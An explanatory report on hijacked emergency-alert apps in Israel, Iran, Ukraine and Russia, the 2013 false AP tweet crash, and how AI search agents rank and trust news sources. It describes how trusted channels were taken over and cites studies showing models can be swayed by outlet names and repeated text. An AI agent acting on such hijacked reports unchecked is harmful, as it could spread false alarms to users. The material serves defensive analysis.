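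### Israel: Red Alert

In October 2023, at the start of the war between Israel and Hamas, a group of politically motivated hackers called AnonGhost broke into Red Alert, an Israeli app that warns of incoming rockets. The security company Group-IB reported that the hackers sent some users notifications, including a false warning of a nuclear bomb (Antoniuk, 2026, *Russian and Ukrainian hackers hijack emergency apps*). "Some users" could mean a handful or many thousands.

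The AnonGhost case is still an important precedent because the group used push notifications for propaganda in a real war more than two years before February 2026. This contradicts the claim in *Information warfare in Iran* (Olejnik, 2026) that nobody had done so before then. AnonGhost's campaign was probably much smaller than the 2026 one, though, and had no visible link to a military operation.

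### Iran: a prayer app on the first day of the war

BadeSaba Calendar is an Iranian app that tells Muslims when to pray. At 9.52 am Tehran time on 28 February 2026, shortly after the first explosions of the American and Israeli attack, it sent its users a notification that began "Help has arrived". It was the tenth day of Ramadan, when fasting Muslims have particular reason to follow prayer times. Over the next 30 minutes, more messages called on soldiers to lay down their weapons and promised them amnesty. *Cyber retaliation from Iran is a problem for U.S. companies* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the security company Flashpoint also found an appeal for a "People's Army" to defend the users' "Iranian brothers". The next day the app sent surrender instructions for ordinary members of the Revolutionary Guards, and places where protesters could supposedly gather safely.

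Users trusted BadeSaba for prayer times, but few can have believed that its developers were behind the messages to the army. Most of the messages were appeals, with little in them that could be true or false. But the list of safe gathering places was a factual claim that people might have risked their lives on, and they couldn't tell from the app's name whether it was right.

Gerut puts the app's downloads at more than 5 million, and Olejnik puts its installs at 37 million. Both could be correct. The smaller figure comes from Google's app store, according to a Wired report that Schneier (2026) quotes in *Hacked App Part of US/Israeli Propaganda Campaign Against Iran*. The store shows downloads in broad ranges, so "more than 5 million" could mean anything up to 10 million, and it doesn't count downloads from the domestic app stores that many Iranians use. Neither figure shows how many people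 got the messages, because install counts usually include people who have since deleted an app or changed phones.

An internet shutdown makes the number even harder to estimate. A reader's comment on Schneier's blog post cited the same Wired article as saying that the authorities had blocked the internet for most Iranians. Phones that were cut off could not have shown the message at 9.52. Delivery services can hold a message until a phone reconnects, so some users may have read many hours later that help had arrived.

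Commentators soon attributed the hack to Israel, the United States or both. Schneier's headline presents American and Israeli responsibility as a fact, but in the text he says only that a government was probably behind it, given its speed, and that he can easily imagine either country already had access to the app. He cites no officials or technical evidence. Wired reported that nobody had claimed the hack.

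Olejnik's argument about timing is the best evidence of planning. He reasons that the intruders could not have broken in that same morning, so they probably had access to the app's servers for weeks or months. That may overstate the time needed, since a stolen console password can be enough to send a notification. Even so, the intruders had access ready when the bombs fell. This fits a government that knew the hour of the attack, but it would also fit a group of exiles who already had a way in and acted when they heard the news. Olejnik notes that the wording closely followed President Trump's public offers of immunity, which anyone could have copied.

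A user who wanted to check the messages would have had trouble finding a working Iranian source. According to Olejnik, the news agencies IRNA and ISNA and the news sites Tabnak, Asr-e Iran and Rokna were hacked or went offline at the same time. Some displayed a text announcing a "crippling blow" to the Revolutionary Guards and the Basij militia. Olejnik warns that some reports of these hacks may be propaganda, but says hackers are confirmed to have replaced text on several sites. By the following day, Flashpoint said, hackers aligned with Tehran were running psychological operations that imitated the BadeSaba hack.

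### Ukraine: Air Alert

Air Alert (*Povitriana Tryvoha*) is much closer to the kind of source an AI agent might consult, because its only purpose is to warn people of attack. The Ukrainian companies Ajax Systems and Stfalcon built it in 2022 with support from the Ministry of Digital Transformation. By January 2026 it had 6.6 million active users, according to Ajax. Users choose a region, and the app sounds an alarm for missiles, drones, chemical hazards and other threats there, even if the phone is on silent.

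The timetable below covers the Ukrainian attack and the Russian one that followed. The Ukrainian times come from h.ua's *Додаток «Повітряна тривога» ймовірно зламали* (2026), a digest of local reports. The separate alert service eTryvoga recorded the first false warning about a minute later, according to The Insider's *Hackers send nuclear attack alerts to app users in Russia and Ukraine* (2026).

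| Kyiv time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 November, 22.47 | Air Alert users in Kyiv receive false warnings of radiation, a chemical hazard, street fighting and missile strikes; the app's map turns red across all of Ukraine |
| 22.48 | A message in Russian announces a nuclear alert and the launch of an Oreshnik missile |
| 23.02 | The Air Force says the enemy has probably hacked or interfered with the app, and that there is no radiation threat |
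| 23.10 | The app shows an error message |
| 2 November, about 1.45 | The Russian emergencies ministry's app sends a false nuclear warning (2.45 in Moscow) |
| About half an hour later | The ministry announces a cyberattack |
| By 4.00 | The ministry says the situation is under control |

The warnings were convincing at first. Antoniuk, a reporter in Kyiv who received several, writes that they looked genuine and came with the app's usual emergency voice. The authorities had also been warning of another large Russian strike in the coming days, possibly on Kyiv's energy supply. The Oreshnik mentioned in the Russian message is a real ballistic missile that can carry nuclear warheads.

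The Air Force denied the alerts fifteen minutes after the first one went out. The State Emergency Service then said that the national warning system was working normally, and the Kyiv city authorities said the same of their own app, Kyiv Digital. Officials in Kharkiv told residents that the radiation and chemical warnings there were false. The Straits Times' *Ukrainian air force says public air raid alert app sent erroneous alerts* (2026), published shortly before 1 am Kyiv time, carried the denial in its headline. People reading about the alerts abroad therefore learned at once that they were false, unlike the people in Kyiv who had received them first.

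On 4 November the developers of the Air Alert app said that someone had gained access to the control panel that duty operators use to issue alerts, as 24 Kanal's *Розробники "Повітряної тривоги" дали розлогий коментар про злам застосунка* (2026) reports. The software on people's phones was untouched. The intruder used the panel to send the standard hazard warnings and some custom messages in Russian. The system also includes the phone apps, an API and a network of sirens. The engineers switched off the panel and the servers, and say they restored the main functions within two hours. When they published this account, the map of incoming targets was still out of service and a security audit was under way.

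The developers did not say how the intruder reached the panel. A previously unknown group called Hitcore Corp claimed the attack, and the Russian message included a link to its Telegram channel. Lenta.ru's *Кибератака на приложение МЧС России* (2026) reports that the hackers told Mash, another Russian Telegram channel, that they had sent an administrator a virus disguised as a photograph during an online flirtation. This would explain the access, but nobody has confirmed it, and the hackers may have invented the story to embarrass a Ukrainian official. President Zelensky blamed Russia, but neither the Russian message nor Hitcore's claim establishes whether the Russian state ordered the attack.

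The hijacking also led to online rumours that the hackers had obtained the location of every phone with Air Alert installed, or had put viruses in the app. The developers replied that the app doesn't collect or store personal data, and called the rumours a deliberate attempt to make people delete it. Some people evidently did, because the developers also told users how to reinstall it. Anyone who deleted the app would have lost its real warnings a few days before a strike that the authorities considered likely.

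Ivan Slychko, who heads the media literacy department at Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation, said that most Ukrainians had stayed calm and that the denials had come quickly (24 Kanal, *Злам застосунку "Повітряна тривога"*, 5 November 2026). He gave no figures, and his agency was among those that issued the denials.

### Russia: the emergencies ministry's app

The false alert in Russia came from the Ministry of Emergency Situations app at about 2.45 am Moscow time. It told users that nuclear warheads were on their way to every region, and told them to stock up on food for three weeks and hide in their basements. The full text, in Kommersant's *Жителям 33 регионов сообщили о ядерной угрозе после кибератаки на МЧС* (2026), also contains an obscenity, calls Russia a swamp and, like the Russian message on Air Alert, tells people not to worry.

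The same text then appeared on the ministry's regional channels on the messaging apps Max and Telegram, including those for St Petersburg, the Moscow region and Bashkortostan. In the border region of Belgorod it also appeared on the Telegram channel of the local operations headquarters. The ministry deleted the posts almost at once. News channels in Belgorod and Saratov warned readers that somebody was planting disinformation through the official alert system.

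A Belgorod resident who checked the app's warning against the headquarters' channel would have found the same warning there. The same problem arose in 2017, when the false quotations appeared on all of the Qatari state agency's outlets. If the ministry's server automatically copies alerts to its regional channels, a single break-in would explain every copy. The attackers might also have had separate access to the channels.

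The ministry said the attackers had targeted the app's administration panel and the false message had gone to 33 regions, according to Govorit Moskva's *В МЧС назвали уязвимость приложения, из-за которой стал возможен взлом*. DC8044, a hacking group that describes itself as independent and based in Kyiv, claimed the attack, said it had got in through the API, and published what it said were the technical details. The two accounts may describe the same weakness, since administration panels often send commands through an API.

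Responsibility is clearer here than in any of the earlier cases because a president has admitted it. On 2 November Zelensky told the American broadcaster PBS that Ukraine had hacked the Russian system in reply to the attack on Air Alert. Meduza's *Zelensky confirms Ukrainian hackers breached Russia’s emergency alert app* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We just responded on the attack." According to Hyatt's *Zelensky confirms Ukraine targeted Russian emergency alert systems in retaliatory hack* (2026), he added that Ukraine only ever responds to Russian attacks. He did not say which agency had done it, and he does not mention DC8044 in the quoted remarks. A wartime leader has some reason to claim a successful reprisal, but admitting to a false nuclear alarm among civilians also has a downside, which makes the admission more believable.

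The admission is worrying because governments usually deny such operations, as the Emirates did over Qatar. If both sides in a war regard civilian warning systems as fair targets for retaliation, attacks on them will probably increase.

The Russian ministry insisted that the hack had no effect on the main warning system, which uses sirens, loudspeakers, text messages, television and radio, and called the app an auxiliary service. Ukraine's Air Force spokesman, Yuriy Ihnat, similarly said in 24 Kanal's *Чи вплинув злам застосунку "Повітряна тривога" на роботу військових* (2026) that Air Alert was an additional channel and not part of the Air Force's own systems, although the military passes it checked information on threats. Both statements may be true of the equipment, but millions of people rely on these apps for warnings. Radio, one of the Russian ministry's fallbacks, had itself carried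 false missile warnings in February 2023.

### Would a careful attacker have left the same clues?

The Russian message revealed the hijacking of Ukraine's air-raid app almost immediately. The app's operators had no reason to write to users in Russian, cheerfully tell them not to worry, or link to an unknown Telegram channel. These clues were all in the custom text. The radiation, chemical and street-fighting alerts were standard warnings in the app's own wording, which it could issue at any time, so an intruder who sent only those would have left no such clues.

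The hackers had little interest in being careful, because they wanted credit. Hitcore said it wanted to show how vulnerable Ukrainian services were, which would have been hard to do without revealing that the alerts were fake. The Russian alert reads like a joke at Russia's expense. It calls the missile carrying the warheads the P1-SUN, which is a Ukrainian drone that shoots down other drones, and its verb for "hide" is closer to Ukrainian than to standard Russian. Whoever wrote it probably expected Russians to see who was mocking them.

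An attacker who wanted people to act on a false alert would choose a more believable one than the nuclear warnings sent in Israel, Ukraine and Russia. Those were frightening but among the easiest to doubt, because a nuclear attack on a whole country would show up in other sources within minutes. An ordinary missile alert for one city, on a night when the authorities expected a strike, would attract far less suspicion. People in Ukraine are used to alarms that end without an explosion nearby, so many might never learn that it had been false. A few such alerts would do little harm, but a long series could teach people to ignore the alarms. A false all-clear during a real raid might be worse, since it would bring people out of the shelters. None of the attackers described here is known to have tried either, but an intruder at an operator's console might well be able to.

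Even if the message had been better written, the silence of other channels would still have been a clue. In Kyiv the sirens did not sound and the state's emergency alerts carried no nuclear warning, although a report from Lviv contradicts the general account that sirens stayed quiet. To remove this clue, the hackers would have had to break into more systems, which the Russian case suggests is sometimes possible. Checking other channels also takes time. Ihnat pointed out that ballistic missiles arrive so quickly that it is difficult to pass on warnings about them. Someone with only minutes to reach a shelter would be foolish to spend them comparing apps.

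A language model reading the text of these notifications would in some ways be as able as a person to recognise the clues, which are the Russian, the insults and the odd choice of missile. But much software never receives the text. A program that polls an alert API typically gets only a hazard type, a region and a time, and "radiation, Kyiv, 22.47" looks the same whether an operator or a prankster sent it.

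## What happens when machines act on a hijacked channel?

Most of Ukraine's sirens stayed silent on the night of 1 November 2026, but in the western region of Lviv some loudspeakers sounded a radiation alarm that no official had ordered. They were responding automatically to data from the hacked air-raid app. The other well-documented case is from 2013, when trading programs apparently sold shares because of a false tweet from the Associated Press (AP) account. Both systems were much simpler than a language model. The trading programs searched for certain words, and the loudspeakers played whatever signal arrived.

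### The Associated Press tweet

At 1.07 pm in New York on 23 April 2013, the AP's Twitter account posted, "Breaking: Two explosions in the White House and Barack Obama is injured." It was eight days after the Boston Marathon bombing, so an attack in Washington was easy to believe. The Syrian Electronic Army, which supported President Bashar al-Assad in Syria's civil war, said it had hacked the account. In 2016 American prosecutors charged two of its members over this and other hacks.

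The big share indexes fell about 1 per cent within minutes, according to KQED, until the AP and the White House denied the report. The Trade reports that the Dow Jones index fell 145 points and recovered four minutes later. Reuters estimated that the companies in the S&P 500, a broader index, had lost $136.5 billion in value. WatersTechnology's *Post 'Hash Crash,' Social Media Traders Experience Trust Issues* gives $121 billion, perhaps because it measured over a different period, and adds that oil prices and American bond yields also fell.

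These are losses on paper. The index's companies were worth roughly $14 trillion, so a 1 per cent fall in their prices takes about $140 billion off the total even if very few shares change hands. Dawn's *How a phony tweet and computer trades sank stocks* wrongly describes investors "unloading" $134 billion worth of stock. The people who actually lost money were those who sold near the bottom, before prices recovered a few minutes later.

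### Programs, people and cancelled orders

Two weeks after the crash, Rogow (2013) described in the Wall Street Journal article *Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading* how two kinds of program could have caused it together. Keyword programs scan trusted sources for combinations such as "explosion" and "White House" and sell when they find them. Momentum programs, run by high-speed trading firms, sell because the price is already falling. A fairly small firm could therefore have started the crash, and much larger ones could have deepened it. A programmer at a New Jersey trading firm told Rogow that any computer science student could write the keyword program in less than a day.

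Regulators had not identified the firm or firms by then, so this is an informed reconstruction by people in the trade rather than a finding from the order records. Dawn goes further and says most of the sellers were computers. It quotes Joe Saluzzi, a trader and outspoken critic of high-speed trading, who said people would not have reacted that way. Speed is good evidence of automation in the first seconds but weaker evidence for the rest of the fall, since a human trader can read twelve words and sell within a minute.

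Prices can also drop without much selling. Trading firms post standing offers to buy, which they can cancel when something alarming happens. If enough firms cancel, even someone selling a modest amount has to accept a lower price. A firm that cancelled its offers on 23 April would have added to the fall without selling any shares.

There seems to be no published measurement of how much news-reading programs, human traders and cancelled orders each contributed to the fall. *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash*, an academic study of the commentary on the crash, explains that this is hard to measure because everything happened very fast and the trading algorithms are proprietary. Automated trading almost certainly made the fall faster and probably made it deeper, but any figure for its share would be a guess.

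Some programs had the same tweet as the ones that sold but avoided the crash. Rogow reports that they compared the tweet with dozens of other signals, including what the wider market was doing, where other tweets were coming from and whether other verified sources had the story. None of these signals confirmed the tweet, so automatic "kill switches" stopped the programs from trading.

Their checks depended on good timing, though. Privacy International's *False tweet sparks market crash via automated trading* says that Twitter users passed the message on 4,000 times in less than five minutes, and by then the market had fallen too. A program that checked a minute late could have mistaken the reposts and the falling market for confirmation, although the tweet had caused both.

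Privacy International also objects to calling the crash a system failure, because the algorithms worked as designed. That seems right. A program built to sell on news of an explosion at the White House did so, and its designers had relied on the AP's name as proof that the news was real.

### The loudspeakers in Lviv

When the false alerts turned the official threat map red, some public-address devices in Lviv region played the "radiation hazard" signal. The regional authorities explained on their official Telegram channel that most of these devices were small systems at individual sites that take their signals directly from that map, as the local news site Tvoe Misto (2026) reported in *Фейкова ядерна тривога і сирени*.

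The authorities linked the hacked data to the alarms on most of the devices. They did not explain why any others sounded or say how long the alarms lasted. They also did not say how many devices sounded, so it is impossible to tell whether the alarms were heard in a handful of buildings or across whole neighbourhoods.

The explanation largely resolves the conflict with reports, such as h.ua's, that no sirens sounded that night. According to InternetUA, Kyiv's city administration said its street alert system was working normally. Both accounts can be true if officials control the large public sirens separately and only the small site systems were following the map.

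The Lviv authorities also said that hackers were very unlikely to interfere with every part of the region's warning system at once, because no software connects the parts. They listed these as the sirens and loudspeakers, three regional broadcasters and 17 local ones, two official Telegram channels, and the app. This statement is harder to accept, because the app's data had just set off some of the loudspeakers. Perhaps the authorities meant only the equipment they run themselves. If so, the official plan leaves out the link created when a building connects its own loudspeaker to the map.

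Engineers deliberately connect alert systems. *Multi-layer secured architecture of a local automated centralized alert system*, by Hotovych, Nazarevych and colleagues, describes Ukrainian local systems that can receive signals from the regional and national levels and pass them on. It proposes encrypted links, stronger logins and a rule that two people must confirm any mass alert. Encrypting the link between the map and the loudspeakers would not have helped in Lviv, because nobody tampered with that link and it would still have carried the false signal. The two-person rule might well have helped, since an intruder with one operator's panel would have needed a second person's approval. But waiting for that approval takes time, which matters when the alert is for a ballistic missile.

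### Other services on the same data

Anything connected to the app's API could have received the false alerts too. Several services use such data:

- eTryvoga, a separate alert service, had to suspend its automatic transmission of warnings, according to The Insider. This suggests that it had been passing on false alerts, or that its developers feared it would.
- Ajax Systems, which helped to build the app, also makes security alarms for homes, offices and schools. Ajax Systems' *Introducing the solution to notify the public of war alarms* explains that these alarms can take warnings straight from the app through its API, so that nobody has to switch them on by hand.
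- Home Assistant is free software for controlling lights, heating and other household equipment. Home Assistant's *Ukraine Alarm* describes an add-on that checks the alert data every ten seconds and turns it into on-off sensors, including ones named "Nuclear", "Chemical" and "Urban Fights". Owners decide what happens when a sensor switches on.

Only eTryvoga is known to have changed its behavior that night. It isn't clear whether any Ajax alarm sounded or any Home Assistant sensor switched on. The Ajax system was probably less dangerous because the false alerts came late on a Sunday evening, when schools were empty. On a Monday morning, the same alerts could have sent classes to the shelters. The head of one Kyiv school told Ajax that the school had no other sirens or warning system, so its staff would have had nothing on site to check the alarm against.

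The Home Assistant add-on gets its alerts through another intermediary, siren.pp.ua, a public service that copies the original alert data. A householder whose lights flash red may never have heard of that site, and cannot easily tell whether a false alert came from it, the app or an intruder at the operator's panel.

### The tariff headline of April 2025

Markets can also react this way without a hack. On the morning of 7 April 2025, as President Trump's new tariffs sent share prices down steeply, a Fox News host asked the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett whether Trump would consider a 90-day pause. Hassett replied that the president would decide what he was going to decide. Shortly after ten, accounts on X posted that Hassett had said Trump was considering a 90-day pause for every country except China. One was "Walter Bloomberg", a popular account with no connection to the Bloomberg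 news agency.

CNBC aired the headline, and Reuters published a story based on CNBC's report. The S&P 500, which had been down more than 4 per cent that morning, rose to more than 3 per cent above the previous close. The White House then called the report fake news, and most of the gain vanished within minutes. Reuters withdrew its story. CNBC said it had aired unconfirmed information while chasing news of the market's moves.

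This was an honest error, since no attacker controlled CNBC or Reuters. A check on the sender would have passed it. Prices still moved much more than in 2013, although the market was already far more nervous. As in 2013, there is no reliable estimate of how much of the buying came from programs rather than people.

CNBC's explanation also shows the risk of using prices as evidence. If a headline moves the market and journalists run the headline because the market moved, the price movement doesn't independently confirm the story. Counting sources that morning would also have been misleading, because X, CNBC and Reuters all carried the same misreading of an interview.

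Trump did announce a 90-day tariff pause for most countries two days later. The 7 April headline was still false because Hassett hadn't said it, but a program that took the denial to mean "there will be no pause" would have been wrong by 9 April.

### What drops out on the way

In all three cases somebody had the information needed to doubt the message, but that information did not reach the machine or person who acted. The AP's tweet arrived with no supporting reports from anyone near the White House. The keyword program, as Rogow describes it, checked only for a few words from a trusted source, then sent the exchange a sell order, which does not include a reason. The momentum programs then reacted to the falling price. Even a very good lie detector would not have helped them, because they had no statement to check.

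Much the same happened in Ukraine. The Russian text that gave the hackers away on people's phones never reached the loudspeakers, which played only the standard radiation signal. People who heard the loudspeakers therefore had less reason to doubt the alarm than people who read the message on their phones. Ajax's phone app leaves out even more, because its notifications do not specify the type of threat. Its users would not have learned that the alarm was for radiation, which is more suspicious than an air-raid warning because it is much rarer.

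A language model that replaced the keyword program could read the whole tweet and search for other reports, which would be an improvement. One that replaced the momentum programs would have only prices to reason about. The trading agent that Wang and Saxena built, described earlier, receives both news text and market data. A false story could reach such an agent twice, as a report and as the price movement it caused, and the second signal would look independent of the first. The 2013 crash and the Lviv alarms can't show how often this would fool an agent.

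### Why the correction comes late

The market fell and recovered within minutes of the false AP tweet in 2013, and people probably can't issue a denial much faster than that. Someone at the AP had to notice the tweet, establish that it was false and say so through another channel, because hackers controlled the usual one. Trading programs needed only seconds to sell. In the 15 minutes before Ukraine's Air Force denied the alerts, software that checks the data every ten seconds could have read a false alert 90 times, if the feed was still running.

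Machines may also miss or misread a denial because it takes a different form from the original message. The AP and the White House answered in ordinary sentences, which a program looking for "explosion" and "White House" might even have counted as further reports of an attack. The Air Force answered on Telegram, which a loudspeaker doesn't read. The quickest way to stop the machines was to suspend the service, which the app's developers did. Lviv's authorities recorded the failure at 10.49 pm and stable service again at 11.57 pm, so people were without some real alerts for roughly an hour.

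Home Assistant's alert sensors are either on or off, so a false alert that somebody cancels looks the same as a genuine one that has ended. If a household's system was checking for alerts at the time, its history may still show the false radiation alert in Kyiv on 1 November 2026 as a real alert followed by an all-clear.

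## How does an AI agent decide which news sources to trust?

The trading programs that sold on the false AP tweet in 2013 trusted the AP because a programmer had put it on a list. An agent built on a language model also depends on lists written by search companies and developers, but the model itself also learned in training to favour some outlets over others.

### From question to answer

Suppose a false report like PAP's mobilisation story appeared today, and five minutes later a traveller asked an agent whether Poland was calling up civilians.

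The model first decides whether to search. Anthropic's developer guide for its Claude models, *Web search tool*, lists recent events among the subjects that prompt a search. If the model searches, it then writes a query. OpenAI says ChatGPT typically rewrites the user's question into one or more targeted queries for outside search companies. The wording of a query affects which sources the agent finds, before it can assess any of them. A query such as "Poland mobilisation 200,000" would mostly find pages that carry the claim, while "Poland mobilisation denied" would favour denials, if there were any yet.

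The query runs against an *index*, a stored record of pages that a crawling program has visited. Some tools also fetch pages live, and OpenAI lets developers switch that off so that the model sees only stored material. A page can take minutes or days to reach an index. PAP's first false report was up for eight minutes, so an index could have missed it, or stored it and kept it after PAP withdrew it, as search engines did with ČTK's false story. The index records the page's address and when the crawler last visited, but not whether the agency has since withdrawn the text.

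The next step is to rank the pages, which matters because any public website can appear in ChatGPT's search results, according to OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers*. Some outlets have an advantage. PPC Land (2026) reported that in May 2026 Google extended Preferred Sources, which lets users name the sites they want to see more of, to its AI answers and added "Highly Cited" labels meant to make original reporting more visible. Users have chosen nearly 90,000 sites, according to Google's *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships*, which also says Google will prioritize publications the user subscribes to.

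Licensing deals may also affect which sources an agent uses. When The Washington Post signed a deal with OpenAI, the company already had partnerships with more than 20 publishers, covering over 160 outlets. Adam Fry of OpenAI said in 2024 that partners would not automatically rank higher. A reporter at the journalism institute Poynter (2024) tried OpenAI's new search on local news in Florida and found that most of the links went to companies with such deals. This was only one person's test, and the product has changed a lot since.

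Developers can add lists of their own. OpenAI's tool accepts up to 100 approved or blocked *domains* (a domain is the registered part of a web address, such as pap.pl), and Anthropic's has a similar filter. The domain is the system's best evidence of who published a page, because a forger can't easily publish at somebody else's domain. But a domain covers a whole site, so Ukrainska Pravda's lead story and the 2008 blog post that hackers overwrote there would both count as Ukrainska Pravda, and the copy of ČTK's false story on MSN would count as MSN.

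The surviving results go to the model as text. In Anthropic's tool, each result has an address, a title, the date of the last update and the page's content. The address comes from the search tool, but whoever controls the page wrote the title and the content. An unknown blog can start a headline with "PAP:", so the label doesn't show that the story came from the agency. A genuine pap.pl address shows that the agency's site carried the story, but none of the four fields records whether an editor approved it.

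An agent can lose more information at this point. Newer versions of Anthropic's tool have the model write a short program that filters the results before it reads them, which saves money. A filter that kept only sentences about the call-up could remove a correction at the top of the page. If a publisher has blocked OpenAI's crawler, OpenAI's browser may still show the link and headline without the article, so an agent would miss a retraction printed under the headline.

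Finally, the model writes an answer with links. OpenAI notes that the full list of pages consulted is often longer than the list of citations, so a page may influence the answer without being cited. If the traveller's agent passes its answer to a second program that manages bookings, the link may be lost. The second program would then receive the words "PAP reports that", which anyone could have written.

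### Which sources models favour

Most experiments on this question give a model two equally good items, change the source attached to them and see whether the choice changes.

In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models favour particular news outlets. They showed 12 models pairs of stories with the same meaning but different outlets' names, and asked which had the higher journalistic standards. Several models, especially the larger ones, consistently favoured certain outlets, and models with strong preferences mostly ranked the outlets similarly. The researchers then had the models choose one of three articles on each of 3,855 real news events from AllSides, a site that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same story. Swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed the models' choices. An instruction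 not to favour any source did little, and sometimes made the preference stronger.

How a source was identified also mattered. One model, GPT-4.1-Nano, preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80 per cent of the time when it saw the name, but only 53 per cent when it saw the outlet's X handle and 51 per cent when it saw the address of its X page. An agent built on such a model might give a hijacked website more weight than a hijacked account belonging to the same outlet. Khan and colleagues also warn about impersonation, because models treated similar-looking names and addresses as the same source. A cloned newspaper site at a nearly identical address could therefore receive the trust given to the real one.

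Choosing an article is different from believing it, and the models in that study were mostly small and are now old. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, came closer to belief. They invented people, buildings, companies and events, and gave 13 openly available models two tables that disagreed about one detail, such as a birth date. Each model had to say which was right. Its preference for a source was the change in its answer once the sources had names:

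source preference = P(A, sources named) − P(A, no sources named)

P(A) is the probability the model gives to the first table's version. Because everything was fictional, the models could not tell from their training which version was correct.

All 13 models favoured a claim with a source over one without. Overall they ranked government agencies first, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. The agencies and newspapers were invented too, so a name like "Civil Registry of" some imaginary town was enough to sway them. Few models said that the question couldn't be answered. Even with no sources named, and so no basis for choosing between the claims, eight of the 13 gave that option a probability below 10 per cent.

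Repetition overturned the ranking. When the researchers showed the social media version of a claim twice, as two tables from two users, every model switched to it from the government's version, with an average shift of about 34 points. Showing the same user's table twice had nearly the same effect, about 30 points. But when one table listed both users as its sources, the shift was only 6 points and the models stayed with the government's version. So the models were mostly responding to repeated text rather than to the number of people who supported the claim. Retraining one small model and telling it to consider credibility reduced this effect by up to 79 per cent.

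The evidence is mixed on whether an official tone, apart from an official name, makes a model more likely to trust a source. Schuster and colleagues put their claims in plain tables so that style would not affect the results. They cite a 2024 study by Wan and colleagues, which found that models relied heavily on how relevant a page was to the question and largely ignored features such as a neutral tone or scientific references. That study tested older models on disputed general questions. In Wang and Saxena's trading tests, credible-sounding details did make a difference.

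Better evidence exists for newer agents, though not for news. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, had 12 agent models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.7-Flash, search the web for products, hotels and academic papers. They examined pairs in which one item met one more of the user's requirements than the other and the agent picked only one of the two. When the worse item came from a site the model favoured and the better one from a site it avoided, the typical model chose the worse item 68 per cent of the time. It did so 2 per cent of the time when the sites were reversed, and 19 per cent when it was neutral about both sites.

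The researchers also hid the sources and then restored them step by step. In nine of the 11 models, restoring the web address alone brought back more than 80 per cent of the effect. This is mildly reassuring for news, since the address is the part of a search result that is hardest to fake, but less so when an intruder is publishing from the real address.

An experiment by Song and colleagues suggests where such preferences come from. They trained three models to choose between products from invented shops, with one shop offering the better product in 80 per cent of the training pairs. Afterwards the models chose that shop 70 to 75 per cent of the time, even when both products were equally good. Models may have learned to favour reputable news outlets in a similar way, because those outlets are usually right. If so, this shortcut is reasonable, but someone who hijacks a trusted outlet can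 exploit it.

Agents relied on this shortcut more when information was missing. If a listing omitted the price, they reasoned that a favoured shop was usually cheap. Adding the same acceptable price to both listings weakened the preference in all five models tested, by between 3 and 28 points. Early reports of a disaster or a call-up are short and leave out most details, so an agent might depend most heavily on an outlet's reputation then. Nobody seems to have tested this with news.

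Publication dates also matter. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025) describes an experiment that added made-up dates to passages without changing anything else, then asked seven models to rank them by relevance. All seven moved the newer-looking passages up. The dates reversed more than a quarter of Llama 3 8B's choices between two passages. The test measured how relevant the models found the passages, not whether they believed them. For breaking news, a preference for recent pages is mostly sensible. It could help with a hijacking if the index has picked up the denial, which is normally newer than the false report.

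### Implausible reports and old knowledge

A careful person might doubt a drastic report, even from a good source, if it doesn't fit with what they already know. Language models have plenty of background knowledge they could use in the same way, but there is limited evidence on whether they do.

Xie and colleagues (2024), cited by Schuster and colleagues, studied how models respond to documents that contradict what they learned in training. A model that saw only the contradicting document usually followed it if the text was coherent. When it also saw a document that agreed with its training, it tended to side with that one. A lone false report from a hijacked agency looks more like the first case.

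Breaking news complicates this, because a model can't have learned in training what happened this afternoon. At most, it knows that Poland was not at war and had no plans to send conscripts to Ukraine, which makes the story surprising but doesn't contradict it. Real news can be just as surprising. A model trained before February 2022 would have had grounds to doubt the first reports of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. An agent that rejected whatever clashed with its background knowledge would therefore miss some of the most important news.

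It is still unclear whether models discount a usually reliable outlet when it reports something implausible. Schuster and colleagues deliberately used pairs of equally plausible claims, and left pairs that differ in plausibility, such as the moon landing and the conspiracy theories about it, for later work.

It is at least possible to say what a sound discount would look like. Roughly, the odds that a call-up report from PAP is true are:

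(chance of a real call-up × chance that PAP would report it) ÷ chance that PAP carries a false report of one

Suppose, using invented numbers, that on any given day there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a real call-up, which PAP would certainly report, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that a mistake or an intruder puts a false report of one on its service. A call-up report from PAP would then be as likely to be false as true, although nearly everything PAP publishes is true. A PAP report that a minister is visiting Kraków would deserve almost complete trust, because ministers travel all the time and hardly anyone would bother to fake it. An agent that gives each outlet a single trust score would trust both reports equally.

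### Errors on live news

Audits of AI assistants test the whole pipeline on real questions. The largest is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers in 14 languages from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that 45 per cent of answers had at least one significant problem, 31 per cent had serious problems with sources, such as missing or wrong attributions, and 20 per cent had major inaccuracies. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing.

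A companion toolkit from the BBC/EBU team lists kinds of sourcing failure, including invented links and republished stories credited to the wrong outlet. Wrong credit would make a false story harder to trace after a hijacking.

NewsGuard's audits measure only how often chatbots repeat false claims that are already spreading online. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found a rate of 35 per cent across ten leading chatbots in August 2025, up from 18 per cent a year earlier. Between those audits, the companies had let their chatbots answer more questions and search the web. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that both changes made the chatbots more useful for some questions but also led them to spread more misinformation. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate at just over 28 per cent for 11 chatbots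 in January 2026. That audit used only ten false claims, so one or two unusually tricky ones could move the result by several points.

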